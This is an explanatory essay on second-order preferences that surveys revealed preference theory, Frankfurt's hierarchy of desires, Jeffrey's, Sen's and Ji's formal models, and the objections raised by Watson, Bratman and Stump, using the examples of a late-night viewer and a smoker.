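# First-order and second-order preferences: what people want for themselves and what they choose in the moment

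## What is a preference about a preference?

A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. For example, someone might start another episode of a series at midnight but wish she didn't want to. Her preference for the episode over sleep is first-order, because it ranks things or actions. She would also prefer to want sleep more at that hour, and this preference is second-order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) also gives the examples of an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking, an idler who would prefer not to prefer shirking, and a daydreamer who would prefer to stop preferring what cannot happen.

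Philosophers have used the distinction to explain what it means for a person's will to be free and how someone can be at odds with her own wants. Economists have asked a related question, how much a choice shows about what the chooser wants, because much of their theory starts from choices. Philosophers and economists share a vocabulary but do not always mean the same thing by it.

### Preference, desire and choice

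A preference is a comparison. Someone who prefers X to Y rates X above Y, whether or not X is better in some impersonal sense. A desire does not require a comparison. The viewer can want the episode and want sleep at the same time, but she cannot, in the usual sense of the word, prefer each to the other all things considered. A choice is an action, here pressing a button, and a momentary choice is whatever a person picks when the options are in front of them.

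The qualification "all things considered" rules out partial preferences, such as the viewer's preference for the episode because she would enjoy it, or for sleep because of tomorrow morning. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that by "preferences" economists mean, and ought to mean, total preferences, which take into account everything that bears on the comparison for that person.

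Economists call a preference that they infer from someone's choices a revealed preference. The viewer pressed play when she could have gone to bed, so on that evidence she prefers the episode. A stated preference is the one she reports when asked, and at lunch she may well say that she likes to be asleep by eleven. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives the example of a man who talks at length about composers and concertos but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. A reflective preference is the one a person would endorse after thinking it over with the relevant facts. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires "full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". Nobody can observe such a preference directly, and there seems to be no easy way to infer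 it from the preferences a person actually has.

First-order preferences rank courses of action, while second-order preferences are about the person's own preferences. This distinction is separate from the one between revealed, stated and reflective preferences, which differ in how an observer learns of them or in the conditions under which the person would hold them. "I would rather be asleep by eleven" is first-order however calmly someone arrives at it, because it ranks two courses of action, though a sober wish for more sleep can sound like a higher sort of wish. Someone who blurts out "I would rather not find the next episode so tempting" is still expressing a second-order preference, because the wish is about what tempts them.

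The phrase "preference about a preference" can be read in more than one way. The economist Jun Hyun Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, takes it to mean preferring to behave as if one held a certain preference, and distinguishes this from caring about the desires behind the behaviour. In Ji's example, Amy finds the dishes undone. She may mind that they are dirty, that her husband chose not to wash them, or that he dislikes washing them. The last could bother her even on evenings when he washes them willingly. Similarly, the midnight viewer could go to bed on time every night for a year and still wish to be less tempted by the next episode.

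### The assumption that choice shows preference

Economists once explained decisions by how much pleasure people expected from them. Nobody could measure that pleasure, so economists began to rely only on how people ranked their options. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to remove all reference to states of mind from these rankings too, by defining preference through choice.

The simplest rule for inferring a person's preferences from her choices is that X is at least as good as Y for her if she chose X from a set of options that also contained Y. This rule yields a coherent ranking only if her choices are consistent. Economists state this requirement as the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she picks X when Y is available, she must not pick Y and reject X from another set that contains both. When her choices across all possible sets of options meet this condition, an economist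 can construct a ranking that accounts for all of them. Usually the economist can also assign each option a number, its utility, so that she always picks the available option with the highest number.

Revealed preference is convenient because an observer can see and count choices. People misreport what they want, out of vanity or ignorance, and a record of what they did avoids this problem. The theory is also testable, since a single pair of inconsistent choices violates the axiom. *Stating the revealed preferences of choice* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a common attitude among analysts of choice, who treat revealed preference as the gold standard and use surveys only when they have no behaviour to study.

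The assumption has a modest and an ambitious version. In the modest version, preferences are in the mind and choices are good evidence of them. In the ambitious version, as Beck puts it in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, preferences "are just patterns in choice-behavior". Hausman calls the ambitious version completely untenable. He had already argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that its defenders confused the fair demand that economics be testable with a demand that economists never mention anything they cannot observe. The ambitious version still has a following among economists, and several philosophers have recently defended it, some of them on the ground that economists often have good reason to leave the mental causes of choice unspecified.

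One argument against the view that a preference is just a pattern in choices seems hard to answer. People have preferences between things that nobody can choose between, such as winning one lottery prize and winning another.

Even the modest assumption needs care, because what a choice shows depends on how the chooser understood the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he leaves in a hurry. He chose tea over home and then home over tea, which violates the weak axiom. There is nothing wrong with his preferences; his choice changed because he learned something about his friend from the offer. The viewer who presses play every night chooses consistently, but that isn't evidence that she is content with what she wants.

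### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

The standard vocabulary for her discontent comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt wanted to identify what separates persons from other creatures. Animals also want things and make choices, and some appear to deliberate, but only humans seem to want to have, or not to have, particular desires.

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. Frankfurt uses "desire" broadly: a person may want to do something without feeling anything about it, without knowing that she wants it, and while wanting something else much more. The viewer has at least two such desires, to watch and to sleep. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves her, or would move her, all the way to action her *will*. At nine she firmly intended to stop after one episode, but by midnight the desire to watch is stronger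 than that intention, so it is her will.

A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be without, some first-order desire. Frankfurt thought this category too broad for his purpose, as he showed with the example of a physician who treats narcotics addicts. The physician wants to crave the drug because he believes that knowing what the craving is like would help him treat his patients. He wants to be really inclined, to some extent, to take the drug, not merely to imitate the addict's sensations. Yet he does not want to take it, and might sensibly make sure he could not get the drug if the craving came. Taking it would satisfy none of his current desires. Lecture notes from MIT give a more everyday example, in which someone wishes she wanted to give all her money to charity, since only an excellent person would want that, but would be appalled if she ever acted on the desire.

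The viewer's wish goes further than the physician's, because she wants her desire for sleep to be the one that gets her off the sofa. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, which means wanting a particular desire to be one's will. The physician can want a craving without having one, but nobody can want to be moved by a desire she does not have, so the viewer must already want to sleep. Whether she gets the will she wants depends on which desire she acts on when the episode ends.

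On this usage, she has a second-order volition even on nights when it fails. Eleonore Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, found the term ambiguous because it covers both the addict who has reformed and the addict who keeps succumbing. Stump reserved "volition" for a second-order desire that succeeds. Frankfurt's wider sense is more useful here because the people in question are those who fail.

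Frankfurt then compares two addicts with the same physiological condition, both of whom always give in. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants the drug, he wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. Frankfurt argues that by taking sides, the addict makes one desire more truly his own and withdraws from the other. He can then intelligibly say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own, even though it is in a plain sense his own desire. Philosophers disagree about whether siding with a desire makes it more truly one's own.

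The other addict is a *wanton*, Frankfurt's word for a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He too may want both to take the drug and to refrain, and he may reason carefully about how to get it. But he doesn't care which desire he acts on, so he can neither win nor lose the struggle between them. Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, along with very young children, and he allows that adults may be wanton some of the time. He denies that wantons are persons, which the MIT notes reasonably call a bit stipulative.

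Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and without taking a moral point of view. The viewer, for example, may want to want sleep for the sake of the patients she will see in the morning, or for her complexion.

There is also a willing addict, whose case is summarised in lecture notes from Pomona College. He is delighted with his condition and wants the craving to move him, though it would move him whatever he wanted. Three people watching a series could have the same three attitudes as the addicts. One hates what she is doing, another has never thought about it, and the third would not want it any other way. All three press play, and the streaming service records the same event for each.

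### Five ways a choice can part from a want

A conflict between a desire and a second-order preference is only one way in which a choice can mislead an observer.

| Gap | What happens | At midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order conflict | A desire moves the person, and she would rather it did not | She wants the episode and wishes she did not |
| Akrasia | She acts freely and intentionally against her own judgment of what is best | She thinks sleep the better option and presses play |
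| Time inconsistency | Her ranking of the same dated options changes as the date approaches, with no new information | At noon she ranked sleep first; now she ranks the episode first |
| Mistake of fact | She chooses on a false belief | She thinks the episode lasts twenty minutes; it lasts ninety |
| No settled preference | She has no ranking for the choice to show | She watches because the next episode starts by itself, and would as readily have gone to bed had it not |

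Akrasia does not require a struggle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) cites J. L. Austin, who imagined taking two segments of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner when it had been cut to give each person one. He does not snatch them or wolf them down, and he remarked that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Frankfurt's unwilling addict, by contrast, cannot resist his craving, so he does not act freely in the sense that akrasia requires. His is a different kind of second-order conflict. Philosophers have long debated how anyone can act against a judgment she sincerely holds.

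Mistakes of fact can look like odd tastes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences*, consider someone who accepts worse terms to bet that the next coin flip will differ from the last few. It is far more plausible that he wants money and wrongly believes the other side is due than that he likes change, though an observer who insisted on explaining every choice by a preference could conclude that he does. In Hausman's example, as Ye reports it, Romeo chooses death over life because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead, so his choice is poor evidence that he preferred death to living with her.

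*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes the standard theory as assuming stable preferences that do not vary with context. The most awkward case for that theory is a person who has no settled preference. Sometimes more thought or information would complete the person's ranking, and sometimes it could be completed in several ways. Some people may never be able to say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a number of psychologists go further and hold that people construct an overall preference when asked for it, so the wording and setting of the question help shape the answer.

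Second-order conflict, akrasia and time inconsistency often arrive together, and on a bad night the viewer has all three. Each can also occur alone:

- **Second-order conflict alone:** on holiday, a man watches the trashy series he has planned since morning to watch, judges it the best use of the evening, and wishes he had better taste.
- **Akrasia alone:** a diner has looked forward all day to two helpings, has thought all day that one would be better, takes two, and has no wish to like ice cream less.
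- **Time inconsistency alone:** a woman prefers two apples in 51 days to one apple in 50, takes the single apple when day 50 comes, thinks at that moment that she is right to, and has no opinion about her appetite.

Anyone who infers wants from choices needs more than the choices themselves to tell these cases apart. In a second 2008 article, Kőszegi and Rabin argue that without further assumptions or other kinds of evidence, even unlimited data on perfectly rational choices could not show which situations make people better off.

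## Can a rational person prefer not to have the preference they have?

Most people would understand a smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke. It is harder to say whether a rational person could have this wish, if "preference" has the exact meaning decision theorists give it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey tried to formalize her case in *Preferences Among Preferences* (1974), which Ji credits as the first formal illustration of it. In *Rationality & Second-Order Preferences* (2018), Alejandro Pérez Carballo argued that Jeffrey's proposal fails because a minimally rational person must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has.

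### Jeffrey's notation

Economists commonly rank bundles of goods, which cannot include preferences. Philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, commonly rank states of the world, which they write as sentences. Since "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is a sentence, this kind of ranking can include preferences too.

Jeffrey used a symbol, Pref, that joins two sentences into a longer one. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, compares its grammar to that of the logician's symbol for strict implication. If S stands for "I smoke" and A for "I abstain", two formulas describe the smoker:

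S Pref A

(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A)

The first formula means that she prefers smoking to abstaining. The second means that she would rather have the opposite preference. The two do not contradict each other. Nobody can strictly prefer S to A and also A to S, but the second formula ranks the preferences she could have, and does not imply that she prefers A to S.

Jeffrey's general theory of decision also gives a way to work out how good it would be to have a preference. The utility of a sentence X is an average over the possible worlds in which X is true:

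U(X) = Σ u(w) × P(w | X)

Here u(w) is how good the world w is for her, and P(w | X) is how probable that world is if X is true. To evaluate "I prefer abstaining", she considers what her life would probably be like if she preferred abstaining, and how good that life would be by her present standards.

### Sen's ranking of rankings

In *Choice, Orderings, and Morality* (1974) and *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed ranking whole preference orderings, for example by how moral they are. Three options can be ordered in six ways without ties, and a person might rank her own ordering fourth. Sen objected that economists gave each person a single ordering and expected it to describe her choices, her interests and her idea of what she ought to do.

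Someone who accepts that another preference ordering is better still has to work out how to change her own. Suppose a smoker prefers smoking to nicotine gum and gum to abstaining, but then accepts that she should prefer abstaining to smoking. Adding this preference to the others makes them circular. She could still rank smoking above gum, which gives the order abstain, smoke, gum, or still rank gum above abstaining, which gives gum, abstain, smoke. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) takes up Sen's suggestion and settles such cases with a further ranking of the separate comparisons that make up an ordering.

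Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho set out axioms for inferring how people might rank preference orderings solely from their observed preferences among ordinary options. This could help to measure polarisation. However, the method would assign the same ranking to two smokers with identical first-order preferences, even if only one of them was content with those preferences.

### The argument that people must prefer their own preferences

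Pérez Carballo accepts that an unwilling addict has preferences she does not endorse. He denies that preferences among preferences are the right way to model this. A simple version of the reasoning shows why. Suppose that smoking tonight is worth 10 to the smoker and abstaining is worth 8, with everything she cares about already counted, including her health. Suppose also that:

1. She would act on whichever preference she had.
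2. A preference matters to her only through what it leads her to do.
3. She judges the alternatives by her present ranking and with her present information.

She currently values smoking at 10 and abstaining at 8, and she will do whichever she prefers. By her present ranking, a taste for abstaining would leave her 2 worse off, so she prefers the taste she has, and Jeffrey's second formula is false of her. A pill that gave her a taste for abstaining might make her perfectly happy to abstain afterwards, but she has to decide whether to take it while she still prefers smoking.

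In 1980, the philosopher Sören Halldén proposed a theory that has a similar result built into it. It holds that the value of preferring one thing to another is the difference in value between them. In his example, as Ji reports it, a patient is about to lose the ability to tell either water from petrol or orange juice from grape juice. He would obviously keep his preference for water over petrol, because much more depends on it. Ji points out that Halldén only compares preferences the patient already has, and so treats them as ideal from the start.

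The 10 and the 8 already include the harm smoking does to her, so that harm gives her no further reason to want a different taste. If she thinks the harm outweighs the pleasure, then abstaining is worth more to her than smoking, and she craves smoking but does not prefer it all things considered.

### Testing the assumptions

Whether the smoker would act on a new preference depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just patterns in choices, she would, almost by definition. If they are mental states that cause choices, as Strohmaier and Messerli assume in *Preference Change* (2023), she might not. But if a preference for abstaining made her abstain with probability *p*, it would be worth 10 − 2*p*, which is never more than 10, so she still wouldn't prefer to have it. She would be indifferent between the two tastes only if *p* were 0.

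The assumption that a preference matters only through what it leads her to do is much weaker. Suppose that wanting to smoke has a cost of 3, whether or not she smokes, because the craving distracts her or because she is ashamed of it. There are now three cases to compare:

| Her taste and action | Worth to her now |
|---|---|
| Wants to smoke, and smokes | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Wants to smoke, but abstains | 8 − 3 = 5 |
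| Prefers abstaining, and abstains | 8 |

With her present taste she rightly prefers smoking, since 7 is more than 5. She would also rather have the other taste, since 8 is more than 7. Both of Jeffrey's formulas are true of her, and her ranking is consistent. The same thing happens whenever the cost is more than 2, and it could also happen because abstaining is more pleasant for people who don't miss cigarettes, which is probably true of many smokers.

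Other people's reactions can also give a person reason to want different preferences. Sen's 1974 paper discusses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. If both acted as though they cared about each other, each would be better off even by her own selfish ranking of the outcomes. A selfish player who knew that others would cooperate only with unselfish people could therefore have a selfish reason to want unselfish preferences.

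A defender of the argument can say that these cases are irrelevant. If an uncle offered someone a fortune to prefer jazz to opera, she might prefer to prefer jazz, but she would not feel at odds with her love of opera. This seems right about the uncle but less clear about shame. If the smoker is ashamed because smoking is harmful, she has already counted that harm. But if she is ashamed of depending on cigarettes, her shame is about the preference itself, and it isn't obvious why a rational person should ignore it.

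The third assumption also matters, because people can want their preferences to depend on facts they do not yet know. Suppose, leaving craving aside, that smoking is worth 14 to a smoker if her lungs are sound and −6 if they are vulnerable, while abstaining is worth 8 either way. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that her lungs are sound, smoking is worth 10 on average, so she prefers it. But if her taste for smoking depended on the condition of her lungs, she would smoke only if they were sound, and the average would be 12.8. She can prefer that taste to her own without thinking that her present preference is mistaken given what she knows.

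The simple argument is therefore hard to fault when someone judges a preference purely by the actions it leads to and her information stays fixed, but it doesn't work otherwise.

### What a second-order preference gives someone reason to do

Even if the smoker has a coherent second-order preference, as she does when craving lowers her utility by 3, it may not give her a reason to refuse the cigarette in front of her. In 1992, the philosopher Alfred Mele raised the possibility of a decision theory in which higher-order preferences override the lower-order ones they conflict with. On that theory, she should refuse.

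Donald Bruckner rejects this in *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011). He argues that second-order preferences affect what a person should do only when an action would change or maintain a first-order preference. In the table, for example, the smoker gets 5 instead of 7 if she refuses tonight's cigarette but goes on craving it, and her second-order preference remains unsatisfied. She gets 8 if she takes a treatment that removes the craving. So she has a reason to take the treatment, provided its drawbacks amount to less than 1, but no reason yet to refuse the cigarette. If each refusal weakened the craving, she would also have a reason to refuse, because refusing would then help change her preference.

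Bruckner also rejects the more modest view that a second-order preference adds weight to the first-order preference it favours without automatically prevailing. He argues in part that some second-order preferences deserve little weight. His character Kara wants to prefer spending now to saving now, but this seems to give her little reason to spend. He also quotes A. C. W. Bethel, who imagined wanting a Porsche and wanting to be rid of that desire, then concluding that he should get rid of the second desire instead because it was "spoiling my fun". Bruckner finds it hard to reconcile Mele's suggestion with Mele's own view that higher-order desires are not decisive judgments of value. Bruckner would put second-order preferences into the same ordering as everything else the person cares about, where they may or may not prevail.

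This view seems better. If the higher preference always won, Kara's whim would override her considered plans simply because the whim was about a preference.

### Separating the outcome from the preference

Ji's model is one way to put both kinds of preference into a single ordering. An evaluator, Amy, judges the choices of a chooser, Bob, and the two can be the same person. A choice is a pair (*x*, *A*), where *x* is the option Bob takes from the menu *A*. Ji first supposes that Amy cares only about what Bob was willing to give up for the option he took, and not about the option itself.

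Two axioms limit what she looks at. She considers only which option Bob chooses, not how he ranks the ones he leaves, and she neither likes nor dislikes indifference as such. Other axioms come from the standard theory of expected utility, or require her to have one ideal ranking that stays the same whatever the menu. Ji calls the key axiom Relativity. For any two menus, there must be an option in each such that choosing the one is exactly as good, in Amy's eyes, as choosing the other. (Bob may choose a lottery between options, so a menu includes mixtures.)

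Under Relativity, Amy cannot favour a menu for what is on it. Suppose she wants a business partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when he could have had $30. She should prefer the first, even though the second took more money. Relativity also implies that all choices from one-option menus are equally good, because Bob had no alternative.

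From these axioms Ji derives the formula

V(*x*, *A*) = v(*x*) − v(r(*A*))

where v measures how good an option is on Amy's ideal ranking and r(*A*) is a reference option from the menu, which she uses as the standard for judging the choice. A positive value can represent pride and a negative one guilt. When Amy also cares about outcomes, a modified set of axioms adds a separate term for them:

U(*x*, *A*) = u(*x*) + v(*x*) − v(r(*A*))

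Suppose a smoker is like both Amy and Bob. The outcome of smoking is worth 10 to her and the outcome of abstaining is worth 8, but her ideal ranking puts abstaining 1 above smoking, and she judges herself against the ideal option. If someone hands her a cigarette and she has no alternative, she gets 10. If she smokes when she could have abstained, guilt reduces this to 9. If she abstains, she gets 8. She therefore smokes and feels guilty, and a single consistent ranking accounts for both.

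If her ideal ranking put abstaining above smoking by more than 2, she would abstain. In Ji's model, unlike in Bruckner's view, a second-order preference can decide an ordinary action without changing any taste. This is because second-order preferences, in Ji's sense, are about behaviour, and someone who refuses a cigarette behaves as if she preferred abstaining.

Ji also shows why such preferences are hard to detect. If the menu never changes, v(r(*A*)) is a constant, and Amy's ranking of choices looks like an ordinary ranking of outcomes. The same is true of Jeffrey's smoker, who only ever chooses between smoking and abstaining. Ji proposes a test with varied menus. Someone who will receive a share of some money picks the person who will divide it, after seeing how each candidate divided money before. She should favour a candidate who split it evenly when he could have kept more over one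 who split it evenly because he had no other option. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji 2026), a later version, assigns value to each choice from the outset both for its outcome and for what it reveals about the chooser's preferences.

### What the smoker is complaining about

If Pérez Carballo is right, the smoker cannot mean that she prefers smoking, all things considered, and also ranks that preference below another solely because of its consequences. She may mean that she thinks abstaining is better but a craving moves her to smoke anyway. In that case she does not prefer smoking, and Jeffrey's first formula describes the strength of a desire rather than a preference. Or she may mean that smoking is more pleasant but abstaining is healthier, and that she wishes she gave pleasure less weight. She can sincerely wish this only if she is not fully settled on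 the weights she now gives them.

She may also mean that the craving is a nuisance, like hay fever. This is the easiest complaint to defend as rational, and it gives her a good reason to pay for treatment. But a person with hay fever does not usually think that her sneezing misrepresents what she wants, and the unwilling addict thinks something like this about his craving. Pérez Carballo does not dismiss that thought, and he ends by considering two other ways of understanding it that do not involve ranking preferences.

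## Does the second-order preference speak for the person?

Frankfurt thought that the unwilling addict makes his craving less truly his own by siding against it. If the same is true of people in general, someone who acts on a desire she rejects is not fully in charge of what she does. An observer would then have a principled reason to discount some of her choices when working out what she wants.

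### The argument from identification

Step by step, the argument runs:

1. People accept some of their desires and reject others.
2. To accept a desire, in the sense that matters here, is to want it to move one to act. To reject a desire is to want it not to.
3. A desire that a person accepts is her own. A desire that she rejects is alien to her, although it occurs in her mind.
4. An action is fully a person's own doing only if the desire that moves her is her own.
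5. Therefore, when a rejected desire moves someone to act, the action is not fully her own doing.

Philosophers call this kind of acceptance *identification*. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) defends the odd claim that a person's own desire can be alien to her by comparing rejected desires to muscle spasms. When a spasm jerks someone's arm, the movement happens in her body, but she does not move the arm. Frankfurt thinks wild impulses can happen in a person's mind in much the same way. He imagines suddenly having a desire to kill his beloved son and being filled with revulsion by it. The desire is real, but he doesn't really want to kill his son. It gives him no reason to shoot, not even a weak one that his love for his son outweighs. Frankfurt writes of a desire that simply turns up in someone, "What it gives him is a problem." The person has to decide whether to give the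 desire some place among his priorities or none.

The example is persuasive partly because the father sees nothing in favour of killing his son, and few everyday conflicts are like that. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) contrasts two men who reject their sexual desires. One believes his desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. The other thinks sex is worthwhile but expects a celibate life to be more fulfilling, so only he gives up something he values by choosing celibacy.

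The midnight viewer resembles the celibate, because she thinks the episode would be fun. Her desire to watch ranks below sleep in her priorities, but by Frankfurt's own later account, someone who gives a desire any place there, however low, has identified with it. So the desire that keeps her on the sofa is her own, even though she does not want it to move her. Frankfurt can say that her will is not free at midnight, but he can't also say that the desire is alien to her. The argument equates not wanting to be moved by a desire with disowning it, but in ordinary cases of temptation people often don't want a desire to move them and still regard it as their own.

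Frankfurt also concludes that someone who renounces an inclination, and struggles conscientiously to keep it from affecting what he does, is no longer responsible for its persistence or for the conduct it leads to. But suppose a man renounces his temper, works hard at controlling it and still hits someone. His efforts may earn him some sympathy, but the person he hit would still hold him responsible.

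### Why stop at the second order?

Suppose the viewer wants her desire for sleep to win, but suspects that wanting this is making her dull and would rather not want it. She has a third-order desire. If a first-order desire becomes hers only when a second-order volition supports it, that volition seems to need support from a third-order one, and so on without end.

Frankfurt saw this difficulty in 1971. He wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders. His solution was that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson replied that this is merely an arbitrary ban on asking the next question. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also finds the solution makeshift and compares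 it to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which kept paradoxes out of set theory by banning the self-referring expressions that produced them.

*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) recounts that Frankfurt came to think his first statement of the idea "terribly obscure". In 1988 he tried to explain it with arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could check the sum, then check the check, and never finish. She can reasonably stop when her results match and she doesn't expect another calculation to give a different answer. Someone examining her desires can likewise stop when she finds no conflict and expects none. She then makes up her mind, and that decision makes the desire fully her own.

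The comparison with checking a sum does show that stopping need not be arbitrary. But getting the same total twice is reassuring because there is a correct total, and two careful calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer. It is less clear what a lack of conflict among someone's desires is evidence of, since she may not have looked very hard for any.

In 1992 Frankfurt changed his account again. He said that the series ends in *satisfaction*, meaning that a person has no tendency to change her condition. Satisfaction does not require her to believe, feel or do anything further, so there is no additional attitude for her to endorse and the regress never starts. Satisfaction is also part of what he means by being *wholehearted*. A wholehearted person acts on the desire she wants to act on, and no desire of hers at any level opposes it.

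But a lack of any tendency to change can have a bad cause. The philosopher David Velleman pointed out that depression can produce it. Peeters adds that a satisfied person looks rather like a wanton, who does not care which desire moves him. Frankfurt answered that a satisfied person, unlike a wanton, is self-conscious, because her lack of resistance comes from having considered her condition. He also seems willing to accept the gloomier cases, since he says in the later lectures that people may consent to their desires "in weary resignation". But on that view, a viewer who has given up trying to go to bed on time, and no longer minds, has a will as free as anyone's.

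She could also reach this harmony on purpose. Someone whose second-order volition conflicts with what she does can change either one, and *It's Easy Being Free* argues that it may be more rational to change the second-order volition, because such volitions are arguably more responsive to reasons. Bethel, who decided to keep wanting the Porsche and give up the wish to be rid of that desire, would presumably agree. Frankfurt says that the unity he has in mind is purely structural, so he has no obvious reason to prefer one change to the other.

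A person who reflects on a second-order preference does not always endorse it. In *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011), the psychologist Keith Stanovich describes a smoker called John who would prefer to prefer not to smoke. On reflection, John may find that this second-order preference matters more to him than smoking does, which would put more pressure on him to join a programme for quitting or stay out of smoky bars. Or he may find that smoking matters more, in which case Stanovich suspects that his wish to want something else will gradually fade. An observer who knew only that John had the second-order preference could not tell which mattered more to him.

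### Is it only one more desire?

Watson had a more basic objection, which would stand even if the series had a natural end. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so to add one to a set of conflicting desires is "just to increase the number of contenders". Being about another desire doesn't explain why it should settle the conflict. A person might have several conflicting second-order desires and not care which of them prevailed, just as the wanton does not care which of his first-order desires prevails.

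Watson proposed that the important difference is between desiring something and valuing it. To value something is to think it good or worthwhile, and a person who values something also desires it to some degree. But people can desire things without judging them good. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though neither sees any value in doing so. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good and defensible life.

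He then distinguishes a person's valuational system from her motivational system. Her valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead her to judge what is best to do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. The two overlap a good deal, since to value something is partly to want it. She acts freely to the extent that what determines her judgment also determines what she does.

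On this account, people usually begin by asking what to do, not by choosing among their desires. The viewer asks whether to sleep or watch. If she decides that sleep is better, she has the same reasons for wanting her desire for sleep to prevail. Her second-order volition therefore follows from her judgment about sleep, and it speaks for her only because that judgment does.

The two theories disagree about the man on holiday who watches his trashy series and wishes he had better taste. If that means he wants some other desire to move him, Frankfurt's argument implies that watching the series is not fully his own doing. Watson's account implies that it is, because he is doing what he thinks best. Watson seems right about this. It would be strange to tell a man who had looked forward to something all day, and saw no better way to spend his time, that it was not really his own doing.

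Watson's account also has an answer to the regress. A person can reject some of her values from the standpoint of others, but she cannot reject them all at once, because she would have no standpoint left to judge from. So she doesn't need a highest value that guarantees the rest.

In his later work, Frankfurt replies that people reasonably take no interest in many things they recognise as valuable. Someone may agree that learning ancient Greek is a better use of time than growing tomatoes, and still choose to grow tomatoes. Frankfurt argues that what matters is what she cares about, and that caring is more than wanting. A person who idly wants to flick away a crumb would not mind losing the desire, but a person who cares about her garden wants to keep wanting to look after it. She would feel she had neglected something if her interest faded. Judgments of value do not seem to capture this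 difference, but caring does not obviously capture what Watson was looking for either, because people can care about things they think worthless.

Values are also hard to observe. Watson admits that a strong desire can temporarily affect what a person is inclined to judge worthwhile, and that regret may follow when the desire passes. He adds that valuing isn't easy to tell from wanting by behaviour, because both involve trying to get something.

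### Bratman's policies

The philosopher Michael Bratman accepts Watson's objection to a hierarchy made only of desires, but thinks a hierarchy made of something else could work. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), he proposed that to identify with a desire is to decide to treat it as a reason when planning and acting, and then to treat it as one. He later built this into a theory of *self-governing policies*, a person's general plans about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do. The viewer might adopt the policy that after eleven o'clock her wish for another episode does not count as a reason to watch it.

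Bratman argues that a policy has more authority than a desire because policies help connect a person's present self to her future self. A review of his essay collection *Structures of Agency* traces this explanation to John Locke's idea that psychological connections make someone the same person from one year to the next. A person who intends to catch a train tomorrow intends that she herself will board it. Her intention connects her to her future self in a way that a desire for chocolate does not, even if the desire lasts for years. Policies make many such connections, so they help hold a person's life together. Bratman concludes that a person is in control when her policies control her desires.

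This answers Watson better than decisive commitment did, because it identifies something policies do that mere desires don't. It also explains why the viewer doesn't have to inspect her desires every night, since a policy can guide her without her thinking about it.

The reviewer doubts, however, that a single policy can do all that Bratman asks of it. Suppose a man has a policy of not treating his desire for revenge as a reason. This clearly rules out the thought "I want revenge, so I will do this." Bratman says it also rules out the thought "Revenge is justified, so I will do this." But that thought is about revenge, not the man's desire for it, so it is unclear why the policy should exclude it. The reviewer's second worry concerns a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children matters more, objectively, than her own child's. She can still rationally value her own child's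 welfare more. Bratman thinks that valuing it more consists in having a policy of giving it more weight, but he does not explain why such a policy is rational when it conflicts with her belief about what matters more.

Relying on continuity has another problem. The viewer may have adopted her bedtime policy for a job she has since left, and kept it for years without reconsidering. By then it has organised much of her life, and in Bratman's sense it may be thoroughly hers. It doesn't follow that the policy is a better guide than her present wish to stay up, because she may have changed her mind and not yet changed her policy.

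### Where second-order attitudes come from

All these accounts depend on how a person's attitudes fit together, but someone else might have arranged those attitudes. In *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, Stump describes a man who stays in a room because scientists have implanted a device in his brain that makes him will to stay. His will is not free. But suppose the device instead produced a second-order volition, which then led him to will to stay. He would meet Frankfurt's conditions for a free will, even though the scientists would still control him.

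Stump answers by adding the condition that a person has a second-order volition only if her own reasoning, however hasty, unconscious or invalid, leads her to see the first-order volition as good in some way. A wish that a device switches on without any such reasoning does not count. This rules out crude implants, but a more advanced device could presumably implant the reasoning too, and parents, advertisers and friends have always been able to influence people's reasoning without one.

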